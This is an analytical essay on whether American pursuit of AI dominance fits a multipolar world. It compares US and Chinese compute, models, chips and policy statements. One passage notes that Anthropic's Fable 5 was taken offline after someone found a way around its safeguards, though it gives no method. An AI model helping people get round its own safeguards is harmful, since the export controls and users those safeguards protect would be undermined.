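# Whether a multipolar world order is compatible with the American pursuit of AI dominance

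## What would it mean for the two aims to be compatible?

Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power as well as an industry. The United States says it seeks dominance in AI, and some of its senior officials accept that the world again has several great powers, a condition that scholars of international relations call multipolarity. Whether a country can pursue dominance while accepting multipolarity depends a good deal on the definitions of both terms, which people use in quite different ways.

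In an interview early in 2025, quoted by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, Secretary of State Marco Rubio accepted multipolarity. He called a world with one great power "an anomaly" produced by the end of the Cold War, and said it would eventually give way to one with "multi-great powers in different parts of the planet", naming China and, to some extent, Russia. That July, President Donald Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in a preface to the government's AI plan, as Computer Weekly (2025) reported. Trump also wrote that AI and similar breakthroughs could reshape the global balance of power. A government can accept several great powers and still want its companies to sell the most software, but it is harder to accept them while seeking unchallenged command of a technology that the government itself says may determine which countries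 are great powers.

### Poles, primacy and hegemony

Scholars call each great power a pole. *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth) traces the standard definition to the theorist Kenneth Waltz. Under that definition, a pole has an especially large share of the resources that states use to achieve their goals, and it excels in population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and institutional competence. Wealth alone is not enough. *Assumption Testing* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Qatar, which is extremely rich per head but has only about 300,000 citizens and could never field a large army.

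A unipolar system has one pole, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. Whether a state counts as a pole depends on how far it stands above the rest. Ikenberry and colleagues report broad agreement that the world had at least four poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. Real systems only approximate these types, though. During the Cold War, analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union had all the capabilities a pole needs.

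Primacy is a weaker idea than unipolarity. It means being the strongest state, by whatever margin. As the Stimson Center points out, a multipolar system can be unbalanced, with one or two states well ahead of the other great powers, so a country can hold primacy without being the only pole. This is why Rubio did not contradict his earlier remark when, in his *Statement before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2026), he called the United States "the most powerful country on Earth". (Confusingly, "primacy" is also the name of a school of American foreign policy whose supporters want to preserve a unipolar world.)

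All of these terms describe how power is distributed, whereas order refers to the rules and institutions that states live under and who makes them. Hegemony is a matter of order, because a hegemon sets the rules that other states live by and can enforce them. Scholars differ over how benign to make hegemony sound. *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, an Oxford encyclopedia article, describes it as leadership in creating and maintaining the system's fundamental rules. The reference entry *Hegemon and Hegemony* stresses the power to enforce those rules, and adds that a hegemon, unlike an empire, needs no formal control over other states.

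The distribution of power among states need not match the order, meaning who makes the rules. After the Congress of Vienna in 1815, several great powers managed European affairs together, so they shared both power and rule-making. A single dominant state may also choose to work through common institutions, or stop doing so. In November 2025, the United Nations Security Council set up a Board of Peace for Gaza with Trump in the chair. Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, interprets this as the United States gaining power at the expense of collective bodies. The board changed who makes decisions without changing the size of any country's economy or army.

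### How many poles are there now?

C. Raja Mohan, an Indian scholar of foreign policy, argues that the world still has only one pole. He sets a demanding test. A pole must project military power globally, sustain technological and industrial leadership, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the whole system. China does not meet several of these requirements. Its capital controls keep the renminbi out of most international transactions, its armed forces lack the bases and alliances to operate worldwide, and its development banks have supplemented the World Bank without replacing it.

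Mohan finds further evidence in the events of 2025. When Trump imposed across-the-board tariffs that April, the European Union accepted his demands with little protest. Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $300 billion. India refused many American demands but avoided a public quarrel. Only China retaliated, by restricting exports of the rare-earth elements that American manufacturers need, and this led Washington to negotiate. Mohan regards the episode only as a sign of China's growing leverage, since China still could not get the United States to lift its curbs on chip sales.

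Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) hold a milder version of the view in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, where they argue that American dominance has shrunk over twenty years but the country remains safely at the top. A published reply, *The End of the American Era*, argues against their standard for multipolarity because past great powers did not have to equal the strongest state. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all far weaker than the leading power of their day, but they counted as poles because they could influence the other powers' calculations in peace and make a good showing against them in war.

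That reply seems right about history, and the strict view has also become harder to defend as China's economy has grown relative to America's. In the figures Ikenberry and colleagues give for 2009, China's economy was a little under a third the size of America's. Mohan puts it at about two-thirds today. The strict view has counted only one pole throughout, which may reflect its high threshold for a pole more than the actual distribution of power.

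Other writers count two, three or more poles. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, names America and China as the only great powers. The American theorist John Mearsheimer adds Russia, and expects those three to remain the great powers for the next fifty years, according to the magazine India's World. The Stimson Center prefers the phrase "unbalanced multipolarity", meaning that the United States and China stand well ahead but second-rank powers such as Japan, Germany, India, Turkey and France also shape events. It cites a calculation by the foreign-policy analyst Mark Leonard that the countries in the American and communist camps of 1950 produced 88 percent of the world's output then and produce 57 percent now. This is good evidence that power has spread, but weaker evidence that Turkey or France is a pole, because "important player" is a much lower standard than the one Waltz set.

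Compatibility is hard to judge partly because whether the world counts as multipolar depends on how power is measured. One rule of thumb classifies the world by whether one state, two states or a larger group holds half of all "power resources", but researchers disagree about what to include in the total. The Stimson Center describes a widely used index, built on traditional measures such as population and steel production, that puts China already ahead of the United States. The political scientist Michael Beckley instead multiplies a country's output by its output per head, and finds that China has little hope of catching up. The Stimson study questions both measures. Three analyses of 1919 reached three different conclusions, one of them that the world was unipolar. An index based on population and steel also leaves out chips and AI models, so it could miss a shift in power if AI does become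 a main source of strength.

Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a "fragmented multipolarity" in *Can America Embrace Multipolarity?* (2025), a commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS. This order resembles all three systems at once, depending on the issue and the region. States form shifting coalitions for particular purposes, and few want fixed alliances. Cooper evades the question of how many poles there are, but the idea is useful for AI because it allows for a world with several great powers overall and only one or two in a given technology.

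American acceptance of multipolarity may also be limited. Mohan thinks that the Trump administration uses the word to excuse itself from the duties of leadership while conceding no limit on American power. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, disagree with Mohan about the distribution of power but describe similar conduct, with officials speaking of great-power competition while acting as if no rival could exploit their mistakes. Their main example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, eleven days after Mohan's essay appeared. American forces did heavy damage, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the June agreement that reopened it left the regional rivalry unsettled. This is strong evidence against the view that no one can stop the United States. It does not show that Iran is a pole or that unipolarity has ended, since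 even a sole pole can fail to get the outcome it wants.

The most useful threshold for a pole when judging compatibility is lower than Mohan's and close to the one in *The End of the American Era*. A pole is a state strong enough that no other state can simply dictate to it. It also needs strength in more than one area, or North Korea would qualify on its nuclear weapons alone. China qualifies, as the rare-earth dispute illustrates. Russia is a less clear case because it has a large nuclear arsenal but a narrow economy. The world therefore has at least two poles and arguably three, so calling it "multipolar" is defensible but open to dispute.

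### Three kinds of dominance and three kinds of multipolarity

Defining "AI dominance" requires a few other terms. Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The AI stack is the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) also includes data systems and cybersecurity measures in the stack, and lists health care, education, agriculture and transport as fields for the applications.

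Dominance can mean holding the largest share of the world market for the American AI technology stack. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page uses this sense when it predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. Dominance can also mean that American developers always have the best models. A cheaper product that is nearly as good can outsell the best one, so the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) asks for both market share and a technical lead. In the strongest sense, dominance means the power to coerce all other states because they cannot resist what the leader's AI lets it do. Trump's word "unchallenged" could describe either a lead that nobody has closed or a position that nobody could resist.

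Multipolarity can also mean several things. Rubio was talking about several sovereign great powers, each able to refuse orders from the others. Someone thinking mainly about technology might mean several AI powers with models and compute of roughly the same quality. In Mohan's account, China, Russia and many developing countries see multipolarity as a political project to create new institutions and a world in which the United States is not the only country in charge. That project is more about giving several countries a say in the rules than about how power is distributed among them.

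| What "AI dominance" means | With several sovereign great powers | With several comparable AI powers | With several voices in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest market share** | Compatible: customers can remain independent | Compatible, though near-equals will compete for the share | Depends on whether market share brings control of standards |
| **Maintained lead at the frontier** | Depends on whether the lead becomes power to coerce | Compatible only while the lead is narrow | Compatible if the leader accepts rules it did not write alone |
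| **Power to coerce everyone else** | Incompatible by definition | Incompatible: a comparable power could resist | Incompatible in substance: others have a say only while the leader allows it |

The two aims are easily compatible if AI dominance means an American lead in market share, because a country can depend on a foreign supplier and still be a sovereign great power. In the rare-earth dispute, China supplied materials that American industry could not readily do without and used that position to force a negotiation, but the United States remained a great power throughout. A dominant seller of AI would have similar leverage. Its customers would have reason to worry about being cut off and to look for other suppliers, and the larger ones could do so without losing their independence in the meantime.

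Coercive dominance by one state cannot coexist with several sovereign great powers. If one state can dictate to all the others, the others are not poles, even if they hold seats at the United Nations. This would be true even if the United States held such power and declined to use it. Other countries might live comfortably, but their independence would depend on a decision in Washington that a later president could reverse. A great power is a state whose independence does not depend on another's restraint.

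The hard case is one in which the United States keeps its lead at the frontier while several great powers remain sovereign. The historical precedents are encouraging. *The End of the American Era* notes that Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward by the standards of 1914 but still central to the European balance, and that the Soviet Union never came close to matching American technology overall. To be a pole, a country needs enough equipment that is "good enough". If AI behaves like earlier technologies, the United States could have the best models for decades and no country would be able to dictate to China.

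The comparison fails if "good enough" AI no longer suffices. The main reason to fear this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A country that was slightly ahead when this began might then pull further away each month, whereas imitators usually catch up with the leader in an ordinary technology. The country would still need time to turn better models into economic and military strength, though perhaps not much. The Stimson Center notes that the United States had only the nineteenth-largest military in the world in 1939 and by far the most powerful one five years later. So this cell of the table depends on whether a lead in AI widens or closes, and on whether rivals can keep the means to resist, above all nuclear weapons, while the lead lasts.

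The middle column requires more of Washington. A country that insists on always having the best models can tolerate comparable AI powers only if it is content with a small lead, and the word "unchallenged" does not suggest that it would be. Rubio's 2025 concession was about great powers in general, and he did not say that any of them should be America's equal in AI.

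## How is AI power distributed among countries today?

A country's power in AI depends on inputs such as computing power, good models, money, electricity, skilled people and factories, and on how widely people use its AI. The United States is far ahead in some of these and level or behind in others, so any overall ranking depends on how one weighs them.

### Compute

Computing power is the most unevenly distributed input to AI. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026. China's share was about 10 percent, according to the Taipei news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch could use customs records for its estimate because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

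China looks stronger in a simple count of chips, with about 18 percent of the total, because the count ignores how weak many of its chips are. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones, a ratio of only three to one. The gap is wider among the largest data centres, where China has three of the top 60, according to Epoch's July data as reported in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*.

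Chinese companies can also use chips that they do not own. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that they have access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 14 percent of the world total of 20 million. Measured in the same unit, about 900,000 are Chinese-made, 460,000 are legal imports and 450,000 are smuggled. The remaining million or so are rented from data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. A second ChinaTalk writer made a separate estimate based on the likely needs of Chinese models and reached nearly the same total. This supports the first estimate, though the plausible range still runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million and the rented portion is the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a lower estimate of what China owns, at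 less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026, but also finds that renting could add more than 60 percent to what China owns.

### What the 4 percent and 11-to-1 figures measure

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also projects that if Washington tightens its restrictions, America will have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

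The Huawei figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire took each chip's performance from the two companies' published plans and multiplied it by the number of chips each company was likely to make. Nvidia's best chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the plans implied they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Anthropic quotes the study's most generous case for Huawei without saying so. Its figures of 4 and 2 percent assume that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double McGuire's middle estimate. On the middle estimate, Huawei's share is under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

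Later work supports this. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei's output this year would be 1 to 2 percent of America's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion, but Nvidia is also growing, and from a much larger base. Nvidia disputes that China is so far behind, and a spokesperson told The Wire China that the country's ability to build competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact". Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so it has an interest in describing Huawei as a serious rival, much as Anthropic has an interest in doing the opposite. The Wire China pointed out that even by Nvidia's numbers, Huawei would produce far less than Nvidia.

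The 4 percent figure is a sound, even cautious, estimate of one Chinese company's yearly production relative to one American company's. But it is a poor guide to how much compute China has, because it leaves out Huawei's domestic competitors and all imported, smuggled and rented chips. By ChinaTalk's count, all Chinese-made chips together supply only about a third of the compute Chinese companies can use.

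The 11-to-1 figure is harder to trace because Anthropic attributes it to "one study" without naming it. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), published a month earlier, puts the ratio between 9 and 12 to 1, but it describes the present and gives no method. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also uses a tenfold advantage. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives a much higher ratio, between 21 and 49 to 1, but it counts only chips made during 2026 and assumes that America exports none to China and none are smuggled in.

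As a rough check, ChinaTalk's numbers imply that the rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China. The ratio would rise to about ten if China lost all its rented chips and kept everything else. Epoch's shares give the United States alone a lead over China of seven or eight to one. Eleven to one is therefore a believable forecast of what stricter controls might achieve but somewhat high as a description of today, though "roughly tenfold" is acceptable shorthand.

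### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap in models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it in days for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which puts China about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models.

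Open-weight models did much of their catching up in 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, calculates that they matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July of that year, more than a year after its release. By December, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. It is less clear whether the gap has kept narrowing since then. It appears to narrow steadily in Raschka's series, where DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can complete.

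These figures probably understate how far the followers trail. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Raschka notes that American companies may also have had better models in-house before they released them. However, all of these comparisons exclude China's closed models, some of which may be closer to the frontier than its open ones. Brookings puts the lag of China's top models at "several months or more", and Anthropic estimates "at least several months". The evidence is consistent with a lag of three to ten months.

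### Why ten times the chips buys only a few months

The rapid growth of computing capacity is part of the explanation. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If America's capacity grows at that rate, a country with a tenth of it today has about what America had two years ago. So even if the quality of models depended only on national compute, a tenfold gap would put China about two years behind.

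The observed lag is well under two years, so other factors must be helping China. One is that a laboratory can concentrate its chips on one model. A country's chips serve customers, run experiments and train many companies' models, so a laboratory that devotes its share to one model can come closer to an American rival than one would expect from the national totals. McGuire's warning about chip sales relies on this. Three million Nvidia H200 chips, divided among four Chinese companies, would let each build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. China as a whole would still be far behind.

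Chinese laboratories also learn from American models directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce them. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it sells the models and wants the government to act, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs. If the newspaper is right, they are useful for such runs, and rented compute accounts for more of China's success than its share of the total would suggest.

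Compute determines how much AI a country can run as well as how good its AI is. Two countries with equally capable models would still differ greatly in power if one could run ten times as many copies for research, cyber defence or ordinary business. Chinese companies are already short of compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that China's leading developers repeatedly name compute as a core constraint, and that the country has responded by concentrating on cheap models just behind the frontier. The American advantage is larger than the gap in months between the two countries' models suggests, though smaller than the ratio of their chips would imply.

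### Money, electricity and people

American companies also have far more money to spend. McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings. McGuire thinks Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they cannot get enough chips for their data centres. If so, the gap in capital largely reflects the gap in compute, and counting them as separate American strengths exaggerates the lead.

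Goujon and colleagues grade eight layers of AI technology and give China the lead in energy, even against a bloc that combines the United States with its main allies. They regard power supply and grid capacity as the main constraints on new AI data centres outside China. For now, the United States has chips but struggles to connect them to the grid, while China has the power but too few chips to use it.

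The United States and China are closer in AI talent, and their talent pools are more interconnected. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. America's position presumably depends partly on Chinese-trained researchers remaining willing and able to work there.

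### Who controls the chokepoints?

America's share of the world's compute depends on factories in other countries. The Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make Nvidia's processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea are leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and quickly supplies it with data. An AI chip needs the lithography machines, TSMC's manufacturing and the memory, and America cannot soon replace any of them.

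China's difficulties show how much these suppliers matter. Without ASML's most advanced machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, remains at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Huawei's progress also owed much to Taiwan's TSMC, which by McGuire's account illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for it in 2023 and 2024. These may have gone into most of Huawei's best chips. China seems closest to catching up in memory. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts the country one generation behind, with the Chinese company CXMT shipping in 2026 the type that SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. Anthropic stresses that China still cannot make such memory at scale. Both may be right, since a company can master a product before it can make enough of it.

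Control of a chokepoint does not make the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea a pole, if a pole is a state to which no other can simply dictate. A chokepoint gives a state leverage only if that state can withstand the consequences of closing it. China could do so when it restricted rare earths in 2025, and Washington negotiated. South Korea, despite its position in memory chips, responded to American tariffs that year by promising large investments in the United States. Taiwan relies on American support against China and could hardly withhold chips from its protector. The American Action Forum notes that the Netherlands and Japan have worked with Washington since 2022 to keep chipmaking equipment from China. That cooperation could reflect shared interests as much as pressure, but independent poles would not be expected to cooperate in this way if their interests diverged.

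The United States needs these countries' willing cooperation, so calling them dependants overstates its control. A war or blockade that stopped chip production in Taiwan would hurt American AI at least as badly as China's. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon and colleagues, finds that the "G7+" dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but this group includes the whole European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices by itself. The United States shares its strength in manufacturing with a coalition and would lose that strength if the coalition broke up.

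### Who uses whose AI?

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it. Shares of worldwide use are harder to establish because nobody has to report how often they run a downloaded model. Goujon and colleagues judge the American-led bloc dominant in digital applications and services, but expect cheap Chinese open-weight models to appeal widely. They find that even American businesses are moving routine work to open-weight models and paying for the best closed ones only for difficult tasks. SemiAnalysis also reports that Chinese open models now handle many coding and agent tasks, but Anthropic says businesses have adopted them less than closed models.

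An American company can cut off a foreign subscriber to a closed model, and Washington can order it to. Beijing cannot cut off someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi. Chinese open-weight models may therefore spread widely while giving China little leverage over their users, though they do reduce American leverage.

### Are the companies powers in their own right?

Private companies hold most of the American advantage in AI. According to Segal, the federal government spent $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He argues that the leading laboratories now rival states in some respects. The laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do, could set technical standards before governments do, and could cut off a weaker state's access to models or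 computing power during a dispute over taxes.

The case for treating AI companies as poles is persuasive in relation to small countries, but much less so in relation to the United States. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, even while American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran. The government could punish Anthropic even though the military plainly needed its product. In 2026 the administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Goujon and colleagues describe how Fable 5 went offline for all users within days of its launch, after the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to export controls. A company is not a pole if its own government can dictate to it in this way.

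However, company ownership complicates the idea of "American" AI power. A government that wants to use 78 percent of the world's new compute for national purposes must first persuade or compel the firms that own it, and their commercial interests may differ from the government's goals.

### Unipolar, bipolar or multipolar?

The table labels each input separately because no single label fits them all. An input is unipolar if one country is far ahead of every other, bipolar if two countries are clearly ahead of the rest, and multipolar if three or more countries hold parts of it that the others cannot easily replace.

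| Input | Label | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Unipolar (United States) | Depends on chips made abroad |
| **Capital** | Unipolar (United States) | Partly a result of China's chip shortage |
| **Models** | Bipolar | United States ahead by months |
| **Electricity** | Bipolar | China ahead |
| **Talent** | Bipolar | China trains, the United States attracts |
| **Chip manufacturing** | Multipolar | Several indispensable suppliers, none able to act alone |
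| **Raw materials and devices** | Unipolar (China) | Chinese device makers need foreign markets |
| **Worldwide use** | Bipolar | Data on open-weight models are poor |

Segal calls the AI world bipolar overall, and that is the best single description. The case for calling it unipolar rests on compute and capital, which are closely linked, but China has stayed within months of the frontier despite being weak in both. The case for calling it multipolar rests mainly on chip manufacturing, but the suppliers outside the United States and China are too weak in other areas to act as independent powers. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to change this by specialising in part of the AI stack, but doubts that they can if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and money.

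## What does the United States government say it wants?

The Trump administration set out its aims for AI and foreign policy in separate documents. In July 2025 it described AI as a race for "global dominance". In November it rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" as a goal for the United States. Neither document defines dominance. Marco Rubio signed the July document as national security adviser and still held that post when the November one appeared, so the difference probably does not come from two groups of officials failing to coordinate.

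### The end of the "sliding scale"

Before Trump returned to office, American officials already wanted an open-ended lead. For years the United States had tried to keep a "relative" advantage in important technologies by staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. As its own technology improved, it could let rivals buy better goods. Jake Sullivan, then President Joe Biden's national security adviser, dropped this "sliding scale" approach, saying that in foundational technologies the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

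Sullivan was talking about advanced logic and memory chips. Elsewhere in the speech he mentioned AI as one of several computing technologies, which he ranked alongside biotechnology and clean energy, so this was not a doctrine of AI supremacy. But AI runs on those chips, so holding back a rival's chips also slows its AI. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* called the passage the administration's most explicit statement so far of its new policy on investment and export controls.

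Under the old rule, the United States could tell when it had succeeded, because it only had to be two generations ahead, and its rivals could keep improving without defeating the policy. Now that it wants the largest possible lead, it has to count every Chinese advance as a loss, even one that leaves China far behind. Sullivan also noted that sanctions had reportedly forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could not only keep technology from adversaries but also hurt them and, over time, weaken their forces in battle.

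Sullivan has since become less confident about the lead. In a later article in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that American policy had long assumed a durable and perhaps self-sustaining advantage over China, and that this assumption had failed. China was competing through production, scale and control of critical inputs as well as through invention. This suggests that a lead in invention alone may be worth less than he had supposed, though he did not withdraw the 2022 goal.

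### A race for "global dominance"

Trump made AI dominance official policy three days after taking office. His executive order of January 23, 2025, quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), set out to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked for a plan. The White House published that plan as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the plan's authors as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Rubio.

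The government's AI plan calls for America to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to lead in using them. The shorter web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, explains that growth, jobs and discoveries come from the uses of a technology. The government also wants other countries to adopt American models, hardware and standards, and hopes to turn its present lead into "an enduring global alliance". Any country willing to join could buy the full AI stack. The plan warns that if America fails to meet the demand, those countries will turn to its rivals.

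America's AI Action Plan calls for denying adversaries advanced compute, partly because it makes "novel military capabilities" possible. It says allies should adopt American export controls and not sell the goods that America withholds. If they did sell them, Washington could impose secondary tariffs or use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it restrict goods made abroad with American technology. The plan also criticizes the United Nations, the G20 and other bodies for producing too many burdensome AI proposals, some influenced by Chinese companies. It calls for American diplomats to push for rules that reflect American values.

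Some of these goals conflict. America's AI Action Plan calls for leading American open-weight models because they could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value". It also calls for stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. But anyone in China can download an American open-weight model. A government might accept that if it mainly wanted influence, but would not if it mainly wanted the longest possible lead.

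The plan also expresses less confidence in a lasting lead than its slogans suggest. Trump's preface calls for unchallenged dominance, but a passage on security risks describes the dangers of American frontier models as a likely "preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". The administration evidently expected rivals to match each generation of models fairly soon. That was realistic, since Chinese models trail by months. But if the United States expects its rivals to have the same capabilities before long, it cannot be counting on those capabilities to subdue them.

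America's AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, which is an odd comparison if the goal is supremacy. The United States reached the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union remained a great power for another two decades. A similar victory in AI would bring the United States prestige and useful technology, but every other great power would remain one.

### A strategy that rejects "global domination"

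The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) begins by attacking the people who ran American foreign policy after the Cold War for convincing themselves that "permanent American domination of the entire world" was good for the country. The administration mainly objects that these officials took on global burdens that voters would not carry forever, lost industry to free trade, and let allies leave much of their defence to the United States. The strategy concludes that the goal of permanent domination was both undesirable and impossible.

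The administration instead adopts a principle it calls "balance of power". It says it will not let any nation become dominant enough to threaten American interests, and will work with allies to maintain global and regional balances. But it will not spend "blood and treasure" on limiting every great and middle power, since larger and richer countries have always had outsized influence. It describes economic relations with China as relations between "near-peers", and says that in the Middle East superpower competition has given way to "great power jockeying". These positions fit a multipolar world, or at least one with more than one pole.

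The same document also sets the goal of strengthening American "power and preeminence". The administration wants the strongest economy, the most capable military and the most advanced technology in the world. It wants other countries to choose between "an American-led world of sovereign countries" and a parallel one under the influence of distant powers. In the Western Hemisphere, it also intends to keep outside competitors from owning or controlling vital assets. Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that where American interests were concerned, cooperation from governments in the region "is not optional", and a state that accepted those terms could not be a pole in a multipolar order.

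Four of the five core interests listed in the strategy concern particular regions, and most of these are fairly modest, such as preventing an adversary from dominating the Middle East. The fifth, which is not tied to any region, is to ensure that American technology and standards, above all in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". This list of technologies closely resembles Sullivan's but omits clean energy.

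### What Rubio's remark conceded

On January 30, 2025, a week after Trump's order on AI dominance, Rubio called the unipolar world an anomaly. He made a similar point in another interview, transcribed by American Rhetoric, saying that twenty years earlier the United States had been "a unipolar power" and often had to act because nobody else could or would, but that this world no longer existed.

Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that someone who regards unipolarity as an accident of history will find it hard to justify a strategy of restoring or prolonging it. But he added that Rubio had not mentioned giving up primacy, and that what the administration thinks, says and does might differ considerably.

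When the Action Plan came out, Rubio said that America "must continue to be the dominant force in artificial intelligence", according to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten. In the Senate the following year, he said that America "should lead the world" and was "here to win". These statements are easier to reconcile with his January remark because he was arguing then that the United States could not be responsible for solving every problem, a criticism also made in the strategy about the years after the Cold War. Rubio was giving up the duties of a sole superpower. This did not require accepting an equal in technology, and his later statements suggest that he did not want one.

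### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 go further than either document. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day in Ireland. He replied that America led China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). Read literally, this means that AI will decide which country comes out on top overall, in which case an American victory would end multipolarity.

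Trump probably did not mean anything so exact. The next day, he praised AI and data centres on social media as "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*), which is a claim about growth. He has not explained what the winner of the race would get, how anyone would know that it was over, or what would then happen to the loser.

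Trump's position on regulation changed from week to week. In Ireland, he said that "we can put guardrails" on AI but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about it. On September 14, in posts quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Five days later he promised an "AI Force". According to *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'* (Earle, 2026), the force would look for bad conduct through the existing criminal justice system, and the government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

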